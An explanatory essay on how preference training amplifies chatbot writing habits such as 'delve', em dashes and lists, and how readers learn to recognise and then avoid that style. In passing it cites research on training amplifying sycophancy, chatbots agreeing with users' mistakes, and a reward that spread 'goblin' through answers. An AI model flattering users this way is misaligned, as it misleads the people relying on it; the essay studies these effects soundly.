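# When readers recognize an AI writing style: changing preferences and what they mean for training on feedback

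## How raters' choices shape the way a chatbot writes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use certain words, sentence patterns and layouts far more often than people do in comparable text, and many readers have learned to recognize this style. It comes partly from training. Companies collect judgements on which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones.

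The verb "delve" is the best-known case. Semi-formal, academic-sounding words like it used to suggest a careful writer, but ChatGPT overuses them, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. In April 2024 Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted that he had noticed "delve" in a cold email proposing a project. He said he disliked the word, but his point was that it showed ChatGPT had written the text. Nigerians replied angrily, the Nigerian news site Pulse reported. An essay that ayjay quotes in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) says they were angry because a heightened register, including words like "delve", is ordinary in Nigerian English.

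So one word could pass for polish with one reader and for machine output with another. If people's preferences trained the model, it is odd that people should complain about the result. One possible explanation is that the preferences have moved since the training data came in. Spelled out, that claim has five steps:

1. Raters, who judge answers for evaluation or training, favour some feature, such as an ornate word.
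2. Training turns their preference into a habit of the model.
3. People who often meet the model's text learn to recognize the habit as machine writing.
4. Once they recognize it, they value it less.
5. The old judgements now misdescribe what people want, and a model trained on them goes on producing the feature.

Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. Many studies bear on individual steps, but none appears to have measured how much the same people liked a feature before and after they learned to recognize it, so the chain as a whole is an inference. The first two steps concern the mechanics of training, which researchers understand fairly well.

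### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but doesn't necessarily answer questions well. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

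*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version of the process at OpenAI. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking became one record, containing the prompt, the better answer and the worse one, so a ranking of four answers produced six records. These records are called preference data. Finally, the researchers trained the model to produce answers that the contractors would rank highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had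 175 billion.

Much of the recognizable style seems to come from post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings at comparable lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. A detector is no substitute for a human reader, but word counts also suggest that post-training changes the style. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama continue scientific abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times.

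Raters' comparisons cannot be the only cause of this, because post-training includes other steps. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through the training of five families of open models. It became more frequent in all five during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and does not learn from comparisons. It rose again during preference training in the two families that had released a model from that stage. In the public preference data for those two, winning answers used the construction more often than losing ones, by 14.7% and 26.5% in relative terms. These are observations of finished models, and nobody has yet retrained one with the construction edited out of the winning answers to see how much of the rise disappears.

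### Turning pairs into scores

A pair records only which answer won, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1.3 and B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.1 and raters should choose A 52.5% of the time. That rises to 73% when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

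Nobody knows the true scores, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate them. They adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. It can then score answers that no rater has seen. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, the reference model. The weight of that penalty is usually written β, and a small β lets the chatbot move further from the reference model.

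Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). As Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the derivation, the score of an answer can be rewritten as β times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. (A further term depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one score is subtracted from another.) Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair in which A beat B:

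loss = −log σ( β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training lowers the loss by making winners more probable, relative to losers, than they were at the start.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

If two answers differ only in that one contains "delve", and raters choose that one 52.5% of the time, the difference in score is 0.1. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a β of 0.1 for DPO. With that value, the model fits the raters' choices best when the difference between the two log ratios is 1, so the odds of the "delve" version rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A model that initially used the word in 5% of its answers would end up using it in 12.5%.

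The effect is much larger when β is smaller. Zhang and colleagues started from a β of 0.01 for their runs with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At that value, the same difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the word would appear in practically every answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that, if training reaches its ideal end point, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Real training may not get that far. Still, a slight preference among raters is enough to start the process, and 52.5% is realistic, since Juzek and Ward measured 52.4% for abstracts richer in words of this kind.

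The effect is even easier to see without training. In best-of-N sampling, a system drafts N answers and delivers the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes sixteen drafts, each with a 5% chance of containing "delve", and the drafts would all score the same except that the word raises a draft's score slightly. However small the increase, the delivered answer will contain "delve" whenever at least one draft does, which is 56% of the time.

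Training can make a word more common even if raters do not like it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies chatbots' tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but its first theorem covers any feature of an answer. Training makes a feature more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the feature correlates positively with the exponential weight above. An ornate word can therefore spread because it tends to occur in thorough answers and raters prefer thoroughness. The theorem also implies that this kind of optimization cannot amplify a feature the starting model never produces.

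Zhang and colleagues tested how preference data can give a chatbot a writing habit. They removed the answers containing lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. The model was close to neutral, scoring the version of an answer with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added a small number of pairs, 0.7% of the data, in which the version with the list always won, and the figure rose to 77.5%. Chatbots trained against reward models biased in this way used more lists and bold type. The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept generating new answers for scoring than when it learned from a fixed set. The researchers explain the increase in formatting by saying that it is much easier to add a list than to improve the content. Either a rare but consistent preference, as in this experiment, or a common but weak one, as in the "delve" arithmetic, seems to be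 enough to create a habit.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the word to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because the model's own outputs, including some with "goblin", were fed back into the data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI does not trace the reward to choices by human raters, so the case supports the claim that training amplifies a stylistic preference, but not the claim that the preference begins with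 raters.

### What the scoring formula leaves out

The score in the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the date of the rating, what the rater has read before, or what the rater believes about the author.

Son and colleagues point out that standard methods, including DPO, assume that preferences stay the same over time and treat any change as noise in the labels. Suppose half of a dataset comes from a period when 60% of raters chose the version with an ornate word, and half from a later period when 40% did. The difference in score that best fits all the data is zero, so the model learns that people are indifferent, which was true in neither period. If nine tenths of the data are old, the fitted preference is still 58% in favour of a word that most people now reject. Son and colleagues make the score depend on the date and give recent choices more weight,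 but most preference training does neither.

The missing memory matters because raters judge pairs one at a time. Somebody who finds one "delve" elegant may find it tiresome in every third answer, but no single comparison shows that. OpenAI noticed the same thing about its goblins, which could be charming individually but became a problem when they appeared too often. Raters may also judge the same words differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote them, yet the formula has to give the same score in both cases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the related argument that if working conditions shift raters' state in a systematic way, the shift can enter the labels, and optimization can then strengthen it.

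### Raters, users and readers

Preference data come from raters, but a chatbot also writes for the user who asks for the text and the reader who receives it. One person can be all three, as when somebody asks a chatbot a question, reads two answers and clicks on the better one. In the case of the cold email, they were probably three different parties: whoever had judged the model's answers during training, the sender, and Graham. The rater can also be an AI model. Zhang and colleagues worked with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 made the judgements.

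Another possible explanation for the complaints about "delve" is that nobody's taste changed and the raters' taste differed from the readers' all along. Willison (2024) summarizes a conjecture by the journalist Alex Hern: AI companies often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, whose formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and the model picked up that vocabulary. The evidence for this is thin. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched samples of several national varieties of English for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and did not find them especially common in any one variety, though the samples were small, about a million words for most varieties. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a few dozen contractors may differ from a chatbot's users in many ways besides dialect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method aligned the model with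 the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

A user's preference also depends on what the text is for. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract wants to understand it, and a stray "delve" does little harm. If the same person asks for an email to send under their own name, its value to them depends partly on how the recipient reacts. Graham's reaction has hardened. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Y Combinator founder Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails feel like being …*, he wrote that he had never finished reading an email that was signed by a person but plainly written by an AI. A founder could reasonably prefer the ornate version as an explanation and the plain one as a letter to an investor. The standard record contains a prompt, a winner and a loser, so it doesn't show the intended use unless the user mentions it in the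 prompt.

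## How a style comes to be heard as a machine's

Graham could take "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT only because ChatGPT used the word far more often than people did, he had noticed this, and he had come to draw conclusions about an email's sender from it. Anyone can check the overuse by counting words, but the count doesn't show whether readers notice it or what they make of it. A reader who has never thought about the word "nuanced" will pass over it even if a model overuses it. Readers can also hold a word against its writer when no model overuses it.

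In 2024, the word "delve" was both a tell and a socially marked feature. A tell is a word, phrase or habit that appears much more often in a model's text than in comparable human text. A socially marked feature is one that readers take as a sign of machine writing, whether or not the sign is reliable.

### What linguists learned from accents

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have studied how a habit of speech becomes a social sign, mostly in accents. In 1963 William Labov surveyed 157 adults on the Lower East Side of New York and measured how often they pronounced the r in words like "car" and "guard". *The Linguistic Variable as a Structural Unit* (Labov, 1966) showed that their pronunciation, which earlier linguists had thought haphazard, varied with social class and with how much attention speakers paid to their speech. One woman pronounced the r 2% of the time in casual talk, 26% in careful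 speech and 58% when reading aloud.

Labov also tested how listeners reacted to the r. Most New Yorkers dropped it in everyday speech, but speakers under 40 in every class responded to hearing it as a mark of prestige. He judged these reactions to be well below conscious attention. Evidently, a sound can have social meaning for listeners who don't consciously notice it.

In later work Labov distinguished three kinds of feature. An indicator differs between social groups, but speakers attach no meaning to it and do not adjust it to the occasion. A marker shifts with the formality of the occasion and provokes consistent reactions, even from people who are unaware of it. A stereotype is openly discussed and often mocked. The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. In the New York survey, lower middle-class speakers adjusted the vowel of "talk" to the occasion and reacted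 to it strongly, while lower-class speakers did neither with any consistency.

Labov followed single sounds, while *The social life of cultural value* (Agha, 2003) examines how a whole collection of features comes to count as one recognizable way of speaking, a process Agha calls enregisterment. His example is Received Pronunciation, the British prestige accent. English had no widely recognized standard of pronunciation in the 17th century, but by the end of the 19th this accent was a gateway to the upper ranks of government and the military. Agha argues that its reputation spread through talk about accents, which continues when columnists comment on politicians' speech and novelists use accent to establish a character. Nearly everybody in Britain recognizes Received Pronunciation, though by some estimates no more than 3% of Britons fully command it. The phonetician John Wells, whom Agha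 quotes, says the public's mental image of the accent may not be very accurate.

Machine writing could easily acquire a reputation in the same way. Someone can learn from a magazine article that dashes are a sign of ChatGPT without ever comparing a chatbot's punctuation with a person's.

Not everyone learns to notice a style at the same time. Some people in Pittsburgh pronounce "downtown" roughly as "dahntahn". */aw/ Goes Dahntahn* (Johnstone, 2007) reports that people in the city's working-class neighbourhoods did not notice this in the early 20th century, because nothing drew their attention to it. Later the vowel came to suggest lack of education or a working-class background, and from the 1960s it became an emblem of the city, with the name "Pittsburghese" and souvenirs such as coffee mugs. Only some of the region's speech features became part of that emblem. A woman born in 1917 used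 the local vowel throughout her interview and could not hear the difference between "house" and "hahs". A man born in 1987 performed the accent for the interviewer, got the vowel wrong at first, and called the accent ugly.

### What people cite when they suspect a machine

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, looked for enregisterment in what people say about AI writing. Their larger source is English Wikipedia, where an editor who suspects that a page contains AI-generated text can put a banner on it and add a reason. The researchers collected all 11,882 uses of the banner from October 2024 to September 2026. About half, 6,046, included a reason, and nearly all of the reasons date from December 2025 or later.

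Three coders labelled each distinct reason with the features it named, such as "promotional tone" or "em dash". The labels fell into five groups:

- features of the text, such as its words, punctuation and layout;
- its content, including invented references;
- the author's character or conduct, such as a run of very rapid edits;
- vague impressions, such as "AI-esque";
- outside authorities, such as an AI detector or one of Wikipedia's own pages about AI.

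The other source is 74 completed surveys from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont, who answered open questions about what AI writing is like and what gives it away. Some groups took the survey both before and after a workshop, so the 74 may come from as few as 44 people. Morgenstern and colleagues wanted to know what reasons people give for suspecting a text, and did not check whether the suspected texts came from a model.

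The em dash is the clearest stereotype. Students disagreed about most signs of AI writing but hardly at all about this one, and *Rolling Stone* and *Salon* both ran articles about it in 2025. The "not X, but Y" construction is becoming a stereotype too. One student gave "Not only X, but Y" as a sign, and Wikipedia editors use a technical name for the pattern, "negative parallelism". The counts by Peng and colleagues show that models overuse its Mandarin equivalent, but they don't measure how Mandarin readers react to it. "Delve", the most famous example of 2024, does not appear among the Wikipedia editors' labels, though some editors may have had it in mind when they wrote "AI vocabulary".

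Editors rarely cited these well-known signs. None of the labels for dashes or negative parallelism is among the 25 most common, so each appeared in at most 1.4% of reasons. Editors far more often cited a general mix of vocabulary typical of language models (24% of reasons) or a particular user's pattern of AI use (22%). The best-known signs may be the ones that are easiest to talk about. If so, a developer who removed them would satisfy casual readers sooner than experienced ones.

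### A growing list and shrinking reasons

Wikipedia's editors list suspicious features on a page called *Signs of AI writing*. They add words and examples they have come across while tagging, and later editors can then use the page's wording to justify a tag. Of the 797 editors who placed tags, 66 had also edited the page.

If the editors had settled on a fixed set of signs, further reasons would soon stop adding new labels. Morgenstern and colleagues tested this with Heaps' law, a rule of thumb for how the number of different words in a text grows with its length:

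V(N) = K × N^β

Here N is the number of times the coders had applied any label, V(N) is the number of different labels among those uses, and K and β are constants the researchers fitted to the data. A β near 0 means that new labels have almost stopped appearing, while a β near 1 means that almost every use introduces a new label. The words of ordinary English prose typically give a β between 0.4 and 0.6.

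The fitted β for the editors' labels was 0.59, which means that the number of different labels grows by about 50% each time the number of uses doubles. For the raw wording of the reasons, β was 0.55, and neither curve seemed to be flattening when the data ended. The catalogue does appear to narrow what editors write. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited it and 0.60 for the rest, and a gap remained when the researchers compared samples of equal size.

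Most of the growth is in rarely used labels. Of the 467 labels, 212 occurred only once, making up 1.2% of the 18,106 uses. Part of the growth is also in names rather than signs, because the coders counted variant wordings as separate labels, such as "AIBOLD" and "WP:AIBOLD", or "etc" and "etc etc". The fitted value is therefore good evidence that editors keep finding new ways to state their suspicions, but weaker evidence that they keep discovering new signs.

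While the list grew, the typical reason shrank:

| | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tags with a reason of four or more words | 63–78% (January–February) | 20–26% (August–September) |
| Median number of labels per reason, leaving out reasons that contain only links | 5 (January) | 2 (August) |
| Share of reasons that cite a noticeboard | under 25% (each month to June) | 53–70% (each month from July) |

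The noticeboard is the page where members of Wikipedia's AI clean-up project coordinate their work. Of the 1,801 reasons that link to it, 1,475 contain nothing else. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that mention any feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%.

Morgenstern and colleagues interpret the shorter reasons as enregisterment. In their view, the community has agreed on a core of signs, so its members no longer need to spell them out and can eventually point to the community's own judgement. The shorter reasons could also reflect a more efficient clean-up, with no change in how anyone reads. If somebody reports a user who has written fifty suspicious articles, whoever tags the articles can save time by linking to the report.

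Three editors placed 70% of the tags whose author the researchers could identify. Without their tags, the share of reasons consisting only of links still rose, but it reached 47% in September, compared with 53% in July in the full data. The habit seems to have started with the most prolific taggers and spread to other editors about two months later, as one would expect of a convention. The 11,882 tags are therefore very far from being 11,882 independent judgements.

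### Too neutral for students, too enthusiastic for editors

In over 90% of the surveys, students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about the signs. Some looked for "fancy words" and long sentences, others for plain vocabulary and short ones. They also disagreed about whether grammar mistakes or the lack of them pointed to AI. One student wrote that AI hedges and lacks opinions, and elsewhere in the same survey that it is "very direct".

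The students came closest to agreement on the neutrality of AI writing, which they described as unemotional, soulless and noncommittal. Wikipedia editors complained of the opposite, citing promotional language, puffery and prose that was "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues explain the contradiction by what each group expects. Friends who text each other expect some feeling, so a balanced answer seems wrong. An encyclopedia is supposed to be neutral, so enthusiasm stands out there. On this account, people suspect a machine when a text does not fit its setting, which philosophers of language call pragmatic infelicity. The students' wording supports this. They often objected to excess, calling a text "overly formal" or "too detailed", and one said that dashes seemed out of place in an informal conversation.

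However, the two groups were also thinking of different texts. Chatbots may really be bland when asked for an opinion and gushing when asked for an article about a small town, so both groups could be accurately describing what they had seen. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show both groups the same passages, which this study did not do. Either way, no single set of features will sound machine-written in every setting. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid whatever Wikipedia editors dislike might produce the style that the students called soulless.

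The survey also contained a short argument about ghosting, or cutting off contact without explanation. Person A says it is never acceptable. Person B replies, in a measured paragraph with two em dashes, that it can sometimes be the safest way to set a boundary. Person A answers, "this feels very chatgpt". When the researchers asked why, many students pointed to the dashes, the balanced opinion or the way Person B began by restating the other side's feelings. Others thought Person A was trying to end the discussion. One wrote that such a remark makes it impossible to raise real concerns, because the person it is aimed at now counts as fake.

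People can use "ChatGPT" as an insult, whoever wrote the text. A reader may believe that a person typed every word and still compare the reply to ChatGPT to call it evasive or cold. This makes users' complaints harder to learn from. When someone tells a company that an answer sounds like AI, they may be objecting to the dashes, to the suspected source, or to an answer that avoids taking a position, and removing the dashes would only help with the first.

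### Whether readers can tell

Experiments give little support to the students' confidence. Morgenstern and colleagues cite seven studies in which untrained readers generally performed near chance at distinguishing AI-generated from human text. Some of these studies date from 2020 and 2021 and used models older than ChatGPT, but a 2024 study by Porter and Machery also found that readers could not distinguish AI-generated poems from human ones, and that they rated the AI's more favourably.

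Readers with more experience of AI text are much better at recognizing it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often write with ChatGPT's help can spot machine-written text accurately and reliably. A remark by Wells about accents, quoted by Agha, suggests why. A working-class Liverpool accent sounds British to someone from Chicago, English to someone from Glasgow and working-class to someone from Liverpool. All three are right, but people who have heard more of the accent can place it more exactly. Some Wikipedia editors claim similar precision about chatbots. In 16% of the reasons they gave, editors said that the text pointed to a language model of a particular year, though nobody has checked how often they were right.

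If exposure leads readers to the third step of the chain, recognizing the habit as machine writing, they will reach it at very different times. Professional raters who read model answers all day are likely to be among the first, and people who seldom use a chatbot among the last. An average over all readers could hide a sharp change in one group. The comparison between light and heavy users doesn't prove that exposure causes the skill, because people attentive to style may also be more inclined to use ChatGPT for writing. Testing the same people over several months would help show whether it does.

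### Why an unreliable sign still matters

Even a genuine tell can mislead a reader who relies on it alone. Suppose half of the emails written by a chatbot contain an em dash, only 5% of those written by people do, and one email in ten comes from a chatbot. Out of 1,000 emails, 50 from the chatbot and 45 from people will contain a dash. The dash is ten times as common in the chatbot's writing, yet a reader who treats it as proof will be wrong for about 47% of the emails that contain one.

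Readers seldom learn of such mistakes. Someone who deletes an email because of a dash doesn't usually find out who wrote it, so they go on believing that dashes are a sign of AI, and others can adopt that belief without any evidence of their own. The fourth step of the argument requires only that readers value a feature less once they associate it with a machine, which they may do whether or not the association is accurate.

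Written lists can make an uncertain sign of AI writing seem more reliable than it is. Wikipedia's catalogue includes a warning that its features are not definitive signs, but Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people treat them as definitive, particularly outside Wikipedia. One of their examples is Humanizer, a set of instructions for AI agents that turns the catalogue into a numbered list of patterns to remove from a text. It had over 63,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in early November 2026. Some of those patterns are objectionable mainly because they break an encyclopedia's requirement of neutrality, which doesn't apply to texts such as cover letters.

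A mistaken accusation harms the writer, and some writers are at greater risk of one than others. The Nigerians who objected to Graham's post were defending a register they had learned long before ChatGPT existed. AI detectors can add to the problem. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which overall accuracy was 96% on human-written text but 76% on human-written text that had been machine-translated into English. Also in 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers.

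Academic publishing has a similar problem, and there a reader's suspicion can end someone's career. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), Lepp and Smith describe signs of language discrimination in computer science publishing, and of resistance to it. Morgenstern and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence that accusations of AI use can be a way to police who takes part in producing knowledge. A researcher who writes English as a second language may have good reason to get help from a chatbot, and a good chance of being suspected even without using one.

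## What writers do once a word is known as a sign of AI

A writer who knows that readers will hold a word against them has a reason to stop using it. Avoidance means using a word or habit less because it has become a sign of AI, while adoption means using it more after seeing it often in a chatbot's text. The same exposure can lead to either response. After reading "delve" in twenty ChatGPT drafts, one person may start saying it in meetings and another may start deleting it.

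Whether writers keep using a word seems to depend mainly on whether they have noticed it and know its reputation. The stakes probably matter too, since a researcher submitting a paper has more to lose from a reader's suspicion than somebody chatting on a podcast. Most of the evidence comes from counting words, which researchers can do across millions of documents, but the counts measure what people write and only indirectly what they like.

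### The fall of "delve" in scientific abstracts

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) calculated how often words occurred per 10,000 abstracts in each month, using the abstracts of all 1,294,653 papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and December 2024. They focused on words that other researchers had publicly linked to ChatGPT in March and April 2024. A study of scientific papers by Weixin Liang and colleagues had highlighted "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". Another study by Liang and colleagues, on peer reviews at AI conferences, had highlighted six adjectives, including "intricate", "meticulous" and "commendable".

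Words known as signs of AI, such as "delve" and "showcasing", peaked between January and March 2024 and then declined. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising until the end of 2024. "Is" and "are", which it uses less than people do, continued to become rarer. These less conspicuous signs suggest that authors had not stopped using chatbots.

Geng and Trotta think that the falling words got a bad reputation from their association with language models. They offer two possible reasons why "significant" did not. It is so common that it would hardly make anyone suspicious, and one of their own papers, which had named it, attracted less attention. By mid-January 2025 that paper had 11 citations on Google Scholar, while the two by Liang and colleagues had 87 and 58. But the better-known papers also named rarer and more striking words, so this comparison cannot separate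 the effect of publicity from the effect of how noticeable the words were.

### A bad reputation or a new model

The words would also have become rarer if chatbots had stopped using them. Christoph Leiter and colleagues saw "delve" decline in a selection of arXiv papers and attributed this to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta argue against this explanation because the decline started in April, before the model's release. Authors can edit an abstract on the day they submit it, so they could plausibly have reacted within weeks of the word becoming known as a sign of AI.

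The argument is good evidence that GPT-4o did not start the fall. GPT-4o could still have prolonged it, and earlier changes to ChatGPT or its competitors could have contributed. Geng and Trotta acknowledge that they identified correlations and that establishing the cause would require other methods, such as questionnaires. They did show that the words are easy to avoid. When they told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became rarer, although a few still appeared.

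Later studies have found the same rise and fall but have not settled the cause. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined the full text of 14,262 papers from the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then became less common. The conference publishes its papers once a year, so the start of the decline cannot be dated to within a few months. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) examined journal articles from a single publisher, where "delve" rose in 2024 and fell in 2025 while "underscore" kept rising. It lists greater caution among authors and changes to the models as possible causes.

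The most famous word fell in use while a less famous one rose. Writers avoiding words known as signs of AI could explain this pattern, but so could a developer responding to complaints, who would also start with the famous words.

Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, report a reversal in overall style. They collected 823,293 public Discord messages and 8,429 computer science papers, all from 2021 to 2024. They scored each text by how much more predictable it was to Llama 3, a modern model, than to a GPT-2 model trained on text from before 2022. A high score is supposed to indicate the habits of the chatbot era. In early 2023, average scores rose by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. From late 2023 onwards, they fell 18% and 12% below their peaks. Doshi and Li interpret the fall as writers actively avoiding a stigmatized style.

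There are reasons to doubt this. The fall began months before the best-known papers and posts about "delve". Text about events after Llama 3's training data ends will also be less predictable to it, which could lower the scores even if nobody had changed their style. Doshi and Li did not check their measure with human participants. If the scores can be trusted, the more useful finding is that individual writers differed widely, which an average doesn't show. Of 2,100 Discord users who wrote enough both before and after ChatGPT's release, 18% moved strongly towards the newer style and 21% avoided it. Another 41% changed moderately while writing more about AI, and the rest fitted none of these groups.

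### Picking up words in conversation

Unscripted conversation is a better place than abstracts to look for people adopting a word, because a chatbot can put a word into an abstract without the author adopting it. About a year after ChatGPT came out, Hiromu Yakura of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin noticed that he was using "delve" more, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*.

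To find out whether this was happening to other people, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous speech (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). They compared each word with a mixture of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted so that the mixture closely followed the word's frequency before November 2022. The difference between the word and the mixture after that date is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

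In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). The increase was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all subjects, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. The trend reversed around mid-2024. In the last six months of the data, which run to April 2026, use of "delve" was 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample covering all subjects.

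This reversal, too, coincides both with GPT-4o, which had just become free to use, and with growing awareness of "delve" as a sign of AI. Avoidance of the word seems the better explanation. If people had merely stopped seeing it in ChatGPT's answers, their use of it should have returned to its old level, but it fell well below that. Speakers could also be imitating later GPT models, which use "delve" less than people do, but Yakura and colleagues found no decline in speech for the words that ChatGPT disfavours. Avoidance would also explain why the drop was larger in the sample covering all subjects, where few speakers had taken up the word, because more people may have heard of its reputation than had started using it. The estimate of 35% is imprecise, with an interval from 7% to 57%, and a comparison built on data from before ChatGPT becomes less reliable every year.

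"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have kept their gains in science and technology podcasts. But "showcasing" became less common in scientific abstracts in 2024, and "meticulous" was in a group of six adjectives whose average frequency fell. People editing an abstract may well look for words that would make a reviewer suspect AI, but few people monitor their own conversation that way.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also found signs of adoption in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". "Align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. Six words became less common, "realm"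 and "crucial" significantly so. Taken together, the 20 words increased significantly, while a set of 87 synonyms did not. "Delve" rose by 47%, but speakers used it so rarely that the increase could be due to chance. The comparison also pooled the years from 2023 to 2025, which would partly hide a rise followed by a fall.

Yakura and colleagues also tested adoption in an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two randomly assigned synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words to label an object, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

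That final choice is close to a measure of preference, and it shifted towards the model's word. Exposure can evidently make a word more attractive to people who don't notice the exposure. But "mug" isn't known as a sign of AI. Repeating the experiment with a word like "delve", and telling half of the participants that chatbots overuse it, could test whether awareness makes people avoid a word they would otherwise adopt.

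### News and the web

Writers may also be adopting AI-associated words in languages other than English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, given the first half of each. He then listed the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most compared with the original endings. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in the news in 26 of the 34 languages. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model and the journalists used about equally often fell by 4.5%.

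The English list begins with "additionally", "emphasize" and "revolutionize", which are far less notorious than "delve". The data end in 2024, so they would miss most of any later decline in the words' use. Juzek also could not control for yearly changes in the mix of news sites, which may partly explain why use of the listed words fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. Chatbots may also have written some of the news sentences, so the listed words could appear there without any journalist having adopted them.

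That last problem is more serious for the web at large. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, analysed about 490,000 English-language pages. For pages published after ChatGPT's release, they found these frequencies:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
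| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Em dashes became much more common after early 2025, just when magazines were telling readers that the dash was a sign of ChatGPT. Its bad reputation could still have led human writers to drop it, if machine-written pages more than made up for the decline. In July 2026 an AI detector found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

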